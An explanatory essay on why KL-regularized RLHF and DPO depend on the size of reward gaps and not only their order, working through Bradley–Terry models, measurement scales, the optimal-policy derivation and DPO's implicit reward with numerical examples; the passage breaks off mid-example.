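# Why KL-regularized RLHF and DPO treat reward differences as cardinal

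## Comparisons, scores and the two kinds of scale

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's judgements of what it writes. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably do what a user asks. In RLHF, people then compare responses, a second network learns to give responses numerical scores that fit the comparisons, and the developers train the language model to write responses that score well. OpenAI introduced the method at production scale with InstructGPT, a tuned version of its GPT-3 model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate scoring network, has since become a standard alternative for models with public weights, according to the survey *Transformer-Based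 Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

### What a comparison records

Some developers ask people for scores directly, but the scores are inconsistent. One person may give an output four out of five where another gives it three, and the same person's scoring may drift over an afternoon. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this inconsistency as the reason for showing people two outputs and asking only which is better. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) counts such pairwise comparison among the simplest and most common forms of feedback in RLHF.

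A comparison record contains the prompt x, the preferred response y_w (w for "winner") and the rejected response y_l (l for "loser"). In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a question about the capital of France. Answer A is "Paris." Answer B is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." If the labeller picks B, the record holds the question, B as y_w and A as y_l. It would be the same whether the labeller found B vastly better or barely preferred it. Some interfaces do ask how much better the winner is, but Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

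### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the pipeline that produced InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts, to produce the supervised model. A language model is a probability distribution over responses, and each reply is a draw from it, so the supervised model might give answer A to the Paris question on one try and answer B on another.

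The contractors then compared responses to some 33,000 prompts. To save time, they ranked between four and nine responses at once, and the team split each ranking into pairs, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which was a copy of the 6-billion-parameter supervised model with its last layer replaced. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. After training, it should give the preferred response in each pair the higher number. It will not reproduce every label, because the labels conflict. Ouyang and colleagues found that training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

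In the last step, the language model is trained against the reward model, without labellers. The language model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the language model's probabilities towards responses that scored well. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Here the policy is the language model, seen as a distribution over responses to each prompt. If B keeps scoring above A, the policy learns to give B more often. The labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

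### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The reward model needs a rule that connects its numbers to the labellers' choices. Most teams use one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that a labeller picks y₁ over y₂ with probability

p = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))).

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(r(x, y₁)) leaves

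p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The separate scores have gone and only their difference, the reward gap, remains. Solving for the gap gives log(p/(1−p)), the log-odds of the choice (all logarithms here are natural ones). Each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

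To fit the scores, the developers minimize the logistic loss. For a single record it is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

which is small when the reward model puts the preferred response well ahead and large when it has the two the wrong way round.

| Reward gap, preferred minus rejected | Predicted probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
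| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The loss on one record keeps falling as the gap widens, but disagreement between records limits the gap. Suppose 100 people compare the two answers about Paris, and 80 choose B. Increasing B's lead lowers the loss on those 80 records and raises it on the other 20. The two effects balance where σ(gap) = 0.8, at a gap of log 4, or about 1.39. The records together determine the size of the gap, even though each one contains only a choice between two answers.

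Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the predictions, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to pick a zero themselves, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one can even add a different amount for every prompt and still predict the same choices, since each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. A score of 3 for an answer about Paris and a score of 1 for a poem about a goldfish therefore don't mean that the answer is better than the poem. Doubling all the scores, however, does change the predictions. A gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2, and the predicted share of labellers who prefer the higher-scoring response rises from 73% to 88%.

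### The KL penalty

The policy does not train on the reward alone. A reward model has learned from a limited set of responses, and its scores are trustworthy only for text that resembles them. Push a policy hard enough towards high scores and it tends to end up producing text that scores well because the reward model is wrong about it. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the supervised model from the first step. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the reference model π_ref:

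KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

The KL divergence is computed by taking the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the policy than under the reference model, then averaging these logarithms, weighted by how often the policy gives each response. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. It is large when the policy concentrates on responses the reference model rarely gives. For example, if the policy always gives a response that the reference model gives one time in a thousand, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9.

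Training then maximizes, on average over prompts,

(expected reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which applied the method to language models before InstructGPT, subtracts the penalty from each response's reward, giving r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Averaged over the policy's responses, this equals the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The paper either holds β constant or varies it during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty not only keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate but also preserves variety, since a policy trained on reward alone could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

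Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the reference model gives each half the time, and B's score is 1 higher than A's. A policy that gives B 90% of the time raises the average reward by 0.4. Its divergence from the reference model is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37, and the penalty is β times this divergence. With β at 1, subtracting the penalty leaves a gain of only about 0.03. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04 and the remaining gain is about 0.36. The subtraction makes sense only if reward and penalty are amounts on a common scale, so it matters what kind of numbers the rewards are.

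### Ordinal, interval and difference scales

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), the usual starting point for classifying scales, sorts them by which relabellings preserve the information in their numbers. It distinguishes ordinal scales, whose numbers give only an order, from cardinal scales, whose differences also carry information.

Finishing places in a race are ordinal. They give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, so the runner in second place may have lost by a hundredth of a second or by a minute. Any relabelling that keeps the order loses no information, so the places 1, 2, 3 could become 1, 10, 500. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal, and survey answers may be too. *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there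 is no obvious reason to think the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7.

Temperature in degrees Celsius lies on an interval scale. Its zero and the size of its degree are conventions, so one may multiply all temperatures by the same positive number and add the same constant. Converting to Fahrenheit, for example, means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. The steps from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius and from 20 to 30 are equal, and both become steps of 18 degrees Fahrenheit. The conversion does not preserve ratios, so 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees.

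A difference scale is stricter, since its unit is fixed and only the zero is free. Calendar dates counted in days are an example. One may start the count at any day one likes, which adds a constant to every date, and two dates a fortnight apart stay 14 apart. Stretching the numbers is not allowed, because 14 days would then read as some other number of days. (Stevens himself listed calendar dates under interval scales, which is right so long as the unit is left open.)

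Bradley–Terry scores are on the same kind of scale as dates. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, state as a theorem that when choice probabilities fit the model, scores in its logistic form lie on a difference scale, meaning that the probabilities determine the scores up to a shared additive constant. They caution that the same probabilities fit equally well if the model is rewritten in terms of exp(r) instead of the score r. Those numbers lie on a ratio scale, where they can all be multiplied by the same positive constant but can't be shifted by adding one. Suppes and Zinnes hold that only computational convenience can decide objectively between such forms. The size of the gap between two scores therefore depends on both the probabilities and the formula chosen to express them.

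The theorem also assumes that the choice probabilities are known, but in RLHF nobody observes them. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast reward modelling with public chatbot leaderboards, one of which ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared with one other response, once. The Paris example used 100 people for convenience. With only one person's choice, the reward model has to infer the gap between the two answers from other pairs that look similar.

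Stevens's quick test for numbers whose type of scale is uncertain is to cube them and check whether they still serve their purpose. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 2. Cubing changes the scores to 1 and 8. B still ranks above A, so the new scores agree with the labeller's verdict exactly as well as the old ones did. But the predicted share of labellers choosing B rises from 73% to 99.9%. A policy that raises B's probability from 50% to 90% now gains 2.8 in average reward instead of 0.4, while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays at 0.37.

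Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. That is enough if a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, since cubing the scores never changes which one it keeps. Training with a KL penalty also depends on how far apart the scores are, because it averages them and subtracts the penalty from the average. But labellers record only which of two responses they prefer, not by how much.

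## Why the KL penalty makes the size of reward gaps matter

If β is zero, training maximizes only expected reward. For any one prompt, the expected reward is an average of the responses' scores, weighted by how often the policy gives each response, so it can't exceed the highest score. The best policy therefore always gives the top-scoring response, or any mix of the top-scoring responses if several tie. If three responses score 0, 1 and 2, the best policy always gives the third. It does the same if they score 0, 1 and 10, or have any other scores that keep the third on top, because only the order of the scores matters.

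When β is above zero, the penalized objective has an exact solution that depends on the size of every reward gap.

### Deriving the optimal policy

The result is well known, and Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. The objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

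Dividing by β doesn't change which policy is best, and the two sums then combine into one:

J(π)/β = Σ_y π(y) [r(y)/β − log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The next step is to write r(y)/β as log exp(r(y)/β). Reward and penalty are now both logarithms, so they merge:

J(π)/β = Σ_y π(y) log[π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)].

The numerator inside the logarithm is almost a probability distribution. It is never negative, but it doesn't sum to 1 over the responses. Call its sum Z, and divide by Z to get a proper distribution:

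π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now put Z·π*(y) in place of the numerator. The probabilities π(y) sum to 1, so log Z comes out of the sum, and what remains is a KL divergence with a minus sign:

J(π)/β = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so training can only change the second term. That term is smallest only when π equals π*, so π* is the one best policy.

The exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL penalty. The proof does not use the Bradley–Terry model, and r could be any set of numbers.

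*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by differentiating the objective with respect to each response's probability, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, and setting the derivative to zero. At the resulting optimum, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), a response's reward minus its own share of the penalty, is the same for every response. A response with a higher reward therefore becomes more frequent until its larger penalty offsets the extra reward.

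If B's score is 1 higher than A's for the two answers about Paris, and the reference model gives each answer half the time, the best policy with β = 1 gives B with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%. Its expected reward minus the KL penalty is 0.12 higher than the reference model's, while a policy that gives B 90% of the time gains only 0.03. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives B 99.995% of the time.

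For any two responses, Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

The optimal policy therefore multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β. The factor is ten for a gap of 2.3β and a thousand for a gap of 6.9β. If the reference model gives one response a thousand times less often than another, the rarer response needs a reward 6.9β higher to become equally likely.

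### Which changes of reward leave the optimum alone

The table shows the best policy for four sets of scores when the reference model produces each of three responses with probability 1/3. The last column uses a limit of 0.27 on the KL divergence instead of a fixed β.

| Scores | No penalty | β = 1 | KL divergence at most 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
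| 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.9998 | 0.14, 0.17, 0.69 |

With β at 1, raising the top score from 2 to 10 cuts the middle response's probability from 24% to about 1 in 8,000, even though its own score and rank don't change.

Adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma: two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt have the same optimal policy. The converse also holds. Solving the formula for the reward gives

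r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The policy and the reference model fix the first term, and Z is the same for every response to the prompt. If two reward functions have the same optimal policy at the same β, they can differ only by a constant for each prompt. (The exception is scores for responses that the reference model never gives, which don't matter because the penalty on giving one is infinite.) At a fixed β, then, training uses reward as a difference scale. Bradley–Terry scores are also on a difference scale, so the two halves of the method are at least compatible.

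Doubling the reward model's scores changes the policy in the same way as halving β. How strongly a given β penalizes the policy therefore depends on how spread out the scores are. A β of 0.1 is a weak penalty if the scores are widely spread and a strong one if they are close together.

Developers can instead set a limit on the KL divergence and maximize expected reward within it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* did nearly this by varying β to keep the divergence near a target. The best policy still has the form of π*, with β set so that the divergence equals the limit. If the scores double, that β doubles too, so r/β stays the same and reward is on an interval scale.

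Under a KL budget, the relative sizes of the reward gaps still matter, not only the order of the responses. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 use up the budget in the table at a β of about 6.3, and the middle response then gets 17%, compared with 24% when the scores are equally spaced. A change of unit can't remove this difference, because it multiplies both gaps by the same factor.

If a prompt has only two responses and its own KL budget, only their order matters, because there is no second gap to compare theirs with. For example, if the reference model gives A and B equally often and the budget is 0.37, the best policy gives B 90% of the time whether B leads by 0.01 or by 100. The size of the gap matters when prompts share a budget. If two such prompts share an average budget of 0.37 and have equal gaps, the better response gets 90% on both. If one gap is 1 and the other is 3, the better responses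 get 77% and 98%, because shifting probability on the second prompt raises reward more. So a developer who sets one budget for the whole training set can rescale the rewards for all prompts together without changing the best policy, but can't do so for one prompt alone.

Some algorithms rescale rewards during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, draws a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out that adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number therefore has no effect. In a group of two, the better response gets 1 and the worse gets −1, whatever the gap between their rewards. In larger groups, the rescaling preserves the ratios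 between gaps.

Vojnovic and Yun also show that GRPO doesn't converge to π*. It raises a response's probability above the reference model's when the response scores well relative to its group, but the factor isn't exponential. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and because its penalty behaves in training like a KL divergence with the policy and the reference model swapped. Without the division and with the ordinary KL penalty, it does converge to π*.

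### One model for many prompts

The derivation treats each prompt separately and allows the policy to be any distribution over responses. A real language model uses one set of weights for all prompts, so improving its answers to one kind of prompt can make its answers to another kind worse. When that happens, the size of reward gaps matters even without a KL penalty.

Suppose half the people who ask about a capital want only the name and half want some background. The model can't tell the two groups apart, so it must give both the long answer equally often. The short answer scores 1 higher for the first group, and the long answer scores 3 higher for the second. Each extra percentage point of long answers lowers the first group's average reward by 0.01 and raises the second's by 0.03, so the policy with the highest average reward always gives the long answer. If the gaps are 3 and 1 instead,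 that policy always gives the short answer, even though each group still prefers the same answer as before.

A limited model can also end up far from π* even with the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with bigram policies, which choose each token based only on the previous one. Outputs are either valid or invalid, and β is 0.02. Across eight random base models, the trained policies gave valid outputs 99.6% of the time but had lost most of their variety. Their total variation distance from the target distribution averaged 0.70, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Other bigram policies came much closer, with the best averaging 0.36.

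The size of the reward gap explains this result. With β at 0.02, a gap of 1 counts as much as 50 units of KL divergence. The bigram policy that best covered the target's variety was valid only 43% of the time, and its invalid outputs counted against it as much as 28 units of divergence would, which its greater variety could hardly offset. With β at 1, the same invalid outputs would have counted as much as about half a unit.

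### The Bayesian reading

This dependence is not a flaw if the size of a reward gap is meant to carry information, as it is when the formula is read as an instance of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The formula for π* can be read as doing the same, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and Z as the rescaling factor.

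For example, let the reward be the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive, and let β be 1. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, and their probabilities of being inoffensive are 0.9 and 0.3. The reward gap is log 3, so π* gives the responses 75% and 25% of the time. Sampling from the reference model and keeping each response with its probability of being inoffensive produces the same distribution, which is a Bayesian posterior. Maximizing J means minimizing KL(π ‖ π*), so training approximates this posterior. If the rewards were cubed, they would no longer be the logarithms of the correct probabilities.

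The reading also explains why the trained model should keep some variety, but it requires r/β to equal, up to a constant for each prompt, the log-probability of some definite event, such as the response satisfying the user. Comparisons don't determine that probability. Suppose a labeller picks whichever answer satisfies them and tosses a coin if both do or neither does. If B satisfies 90% of people and A independently satisfies 30%, B wins 80% of comparisons, and it wins the same share if the figures are 65% and 5%. The Bradley–Terry gap is log 4 in both cases, so with β at 1 the policy multiplies B's odds relative to A by 4. The correct factor is 3 in the first case and 13 in the second.

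β is a further difficulty. If r is already a log-likelihood, β has to be 1. Setting it to 0.1 raises the likelihood to the tenth power, as if ten independent pieces of evidence had all pointed the same way, and a factor of 4 becomes a factor of about a million. One can reply that r/β is the real log-likelihood, but then the developer's choice of β determines how strong the evidence is.

Vojnovic and Yun describe π* as a pool of two opinions, the reference model's distribution and a distribution proportional to exp(r), which represents the labellers. The two are combined by a weighted geometric average with weights 1 and 1/β, so β sets how much weight the labellers get. This description doesn't determine what β should be, and the reward gaps still have to be the right size.

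Not everyone wants a posterior. If the KL penalty is only meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, the policy should ideally give the best response, and any preference for variety should be part of the reward. There is then no particular reason to use an exponential. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning, and attributes the loss of variety to the expected-reward objective itself. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. These probabilities still depend on the size of the rewards, and now also on where zero is set. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 would give probabilities of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, while scores of 5, 6 and 7, which have the same gaps, would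 give 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39.

### Training that stops before the optimum

Real training seldom reaches π*. Developers usually make only a few passes over the prompts, because training too long on an imperfect reward model can make the policy worse. One might therefore object that the exponential formula describes a policy nobody uses.

The objection is fair to the formula, but reward gaps matter from the first step. Consider a policy with a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each response, whose probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these numbers. The gradient of expected reward with respect to a response's logit is

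π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

If three responses start with equal probabilities and have scores of 0, 1 and 2, the gradients on their logits are −0.33, 0 and 0.33, so the middle response's logit doesn't change. With scores of 0, 1 and 10, the gradients are −1.22, −0.89 and 2.11, so training pushes the middle response down about three-quarters as hard as the worst one. The KL penalty doesn't affect this first step at any β, because the policy starts out equal to the reference model, where the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

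In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how reward gaps affect training speed. They measure the gaps by reward variance, which equals half the average squared gap between two responses drawn from the policy. When the variance is low, the objective is nearly flat and the policy barely changes. They prove that the time needed to raise expected reward by a given amount is at least on the order of the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. They also prove, for policies with a separate logit for each response, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

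In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used an existing reward model instead of human judgement as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on labels from this ground truth. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the ground-truth rewards while keeping their order, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.11. The other five had variances between 0.31 and 0.63, but ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own responses correctly. Training Pythia with the sixth model raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than training it with less accurate ones.

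After one pass over the prompts, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, though with so few reward models neither figure is precise. Ranking responses correctly mattered more as training went on. Runs with the trained reward models levelled off sooner than runs with the ground truth, and the ground-truth reward could then fall. More accurate reward models also tended to reach a given ground-truth reward with less divergence from the starting policy.

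Multiplying all the rewards by a constant raises their variance but also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimates, so it isn't an easy way to speed up training. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that it didn't change the trends.

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) changes the gaps more selectively. Before each GRPO update, its method replaces the rewards in a group with new ones that maximize the variance while keeping the same mean and the same upper and lower limits, and without reversing their order. The new rewards take at most three distinct values. In tests with two reward models and four runs per setting, the method reached higher ground-truth reward than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps. The ground-truth reward again came from a reward model.

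GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so scaling all the rewards by the same factor would have had no effect. The improvement must come from changing the relative sizes of the gaps. Suppose four equally likely responses have rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, with limits of 0 and 1. The method changes these to 0, 0, 0.4 and 1. The second-best response's normalized reward then rises from −0.19 to 0.12, so training increases its probability instead of decreasing it, even though its rank hasn't changed.

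## How DPO turns the odds of human choice into the odds of a response

DPO gets from comparisons to a policy in one stage, rather than the two that RLHF needs. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the same penalized objective and the same exponential formula for its optimal policy, then invert the formula to find the rewards for which a given policy would be optimal.

### Deriving the loss

Nobody can compute the optimal policy directly from its formula, because the normalizer Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. The Bradley–Terry model only needs reward gaps, though. Solving the formula for the reward, as above, gives β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), and subtracting one reward from another removes the term with Z:

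r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeller picks y₁ is σ of this gap. The right-hand side contains only the probabilities that two language models give to two responses, which are easy to compute by multiplying token probabilities.

The final step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and to apply the same logistic loss that developers use for reward models. For one record, the DPO loss is

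−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

Training minimizes the average of this loss over the records, and the policy doesn't have to generate any text along the way.

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B about Paris equally often, β is 0.1, and the policy currently gives B three times as often as A. The reward gap is then 0.1 · log 3, or 0.11, so DPO predicts that 53% of labellers prefer B. If 80% do, the policy has to give B about a million times as often as A for the prediction to match.

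### The implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues call β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that the policy gives more often than the reference model does and negative for those it gives less often. Its average over the policy's own responses is β times the KL divergence, which is the penalty in RLHF.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO's implicit rewards can represent everything a reward model can. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Such a difference doesn't affect either stage of RLHF. They show that every reward function is equivalent to exactly one implicit reward, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability.

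That implicit reward is the one for which Z equals 1. For example, suppose response A scores 1 and response B scores 2, β is 1, and the reference model gives each response half the time. The optimal policy gives them 27% and 73% of the time, so their implicit rewards are log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62 and log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38. Both are 1.62 lower than the original scores, so the gap between them is still 1.

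DPO therefore discards only a constant for each prompt. It has no separate reward model, but it depends just as much on the size of reward gaps.

### From odds of choice to odds of a response

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(gap/β), and the gap is the log-odds of the choice, log(p/(1−p)). Putting the two together removes the reward altogether:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · (p/(1−p))^(1/β).

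The policy's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds times a multiplier, which is the labellers' odds raised to the power 1/β. The table gives this multiplier for three sizes of labeller majority. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing forum posts.

| Share preferring y₁ (p) | Reward gap | Multiplier, β = 1 | Multiplier, β = 0.5 | Multiplier, β = 0.1 |
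|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 | 9,801 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |

With β at 0.1, a 60% majority for a response multiplies its odds against its rival by 58. If the reference model produced the two equally often, the policy produces the majority's choice 98% of the time. Small errors in p also have large effects. If the true share is 60% but the data suggest 65%, the multiplier rises from 58 to about 490.

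The largest multipliers are less extreme for long texts than they look. Multiplying the odds by 3.5 billion adds 22 to their log. If both responses have 100 tokens, training can do this by making each token of the winner 12% likelier and each token of the loser 10% less likely.

### Matching the labellers' preferences

When β = 1 and the reference model gives every response equally often, the policy's odds of giving one response over another equal the labellers' odds of preferring it. If 80% of labellers prefer B to A, the policy gives B four times as often as A. This ratio rises above four if β is smaller and falls toward one if β is larger.

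In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) aim to make the policy's odds match the labellers' odds. They argue that an ordinary reference model distorts this match even at β = 1. Suppose the reference model gives A nine times as often as B, and 80% of labellers prefer B. The policy's odds of B to A are then 4 to 9, so it gives B only 31% of the time. They propose rewarding the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, instead of penalizing its divergence from the reference model. The objective becomes the average of r(x, y) − log π(y|x), which is equivalent to using a KL penalty with a uniform reference and β = 1.

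A uniform reference model assigns gibberish the same probability as English, and a reward model may not score gibberish sensibly. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model, on the entropy objective, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. They therefore kept the KL penalty for responses to which the reference model assigns low probability and used entropy only for the rest. On Llama-2-7B with β at 1, this cut the average divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, but perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6 and responses became more than twice as long.

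Matching isn't always desirable. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of people believe a misconception, a model shouldn't repeat it in half its answers. Xiao and colleagues require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. For those prompts, at least, their proposal gives the size of a reward gap a clear purpose, which is to reproduce the proportion of people who choose a response.

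### How a single comparison moves the policy

A DPO record contains a winner and a loser but no gap. The gradient of the loss explains how training settles on one anyway. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, each record moves the policy's weights in the direction

β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

The bracket raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) is the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the opposite label, and it scales the record's contribution to the gradient. It is 0.5 for every record at the start, when the policy equals the reference model. It falls to 0.1 when the winner's implicit reward is 2.2 higher than the loser's, and to 0.01 when it is 4.6 higher. If the loser's is 2.2 higher, the factor is 0.9.

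As one response's lead grows, each record in its favour counts for less and each record against it counts for more. When 80 of 100 people prefer B to A, B's lead stops growing at log 4, because the 80 records that favour B then have a weight of 0.2 each and the other 20 have a weight of 0.8 each, which gives both sides a total weight of 16.

Without the weight, 80 equal pushes toward one response would always outweigh 20 toward the other, so the gap would widen forever. The same would happen with 51 against 49. For two responses, the weight therefore makes the result depend on the size of the majority, and not only on which response the majority prefers. Rafailov and colleagues left out the weight and found that the language model could degenerate.

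Most pairs have only one label, so the gap stops growing only if similar pairs counteract it through shared network parameters or the developers end the training. A pair's weight in the gradient also depends on β, because the implicit reward is β times a log-ratio of probabilities. At β = 0.1, the winner's log-odds over the loser must rise by 22 before the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1, compared with 2.2 at β = 1.

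### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO on the assumption that labellers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. Azar and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF agree even when the choices don't fit it, as long as some set of finite scores minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss. (Such scores may not exist when labellers are unanimous.)

The proof starts with any reward function r and its optimal policy. The policy's implicit reward has the same differences between responses to a prompt as r, so the policy's DPO loss equals r's Bradley–Terry loss. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so a policy with a lower DPO loss would correspond to a reward function with a lower Bradley–Terry loss. Therefore, if r has the lowest possible Bradley–Terry loss, its optimal policy has the lowest possible DPO loss.

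Circular preferences are an example. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A, and the data contain each pair equally often. No scores can reproduce these shares. The loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, which predicts a 50–50 split for every pair rather than the labellers' 80–20. RLHF and DPO then both leave the reference model unchanged.

### When limited models pull them apart

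The proof assumes that the reward model can represent any scores and the policy any distribution. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when one or both are limited in what they can represent. It assumes that true Bradley–Terry rewards exist, allows unlimited data and perfect optimization, and judges each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

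| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the true optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if the reward model can represent exactly the policy's possible implicit rewards; otherwise either can be better |

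An example shows why a limited policy matters. Suppose three equally common prompts each have a short and a long answer. 99% of people prefer the long answer on the first prompt, and 80% prefer the short answer on each of the other two. The policy can't tell the prompts apart, so it has to give the long answer equally often on all three. The reference model gives the long answer half the time.

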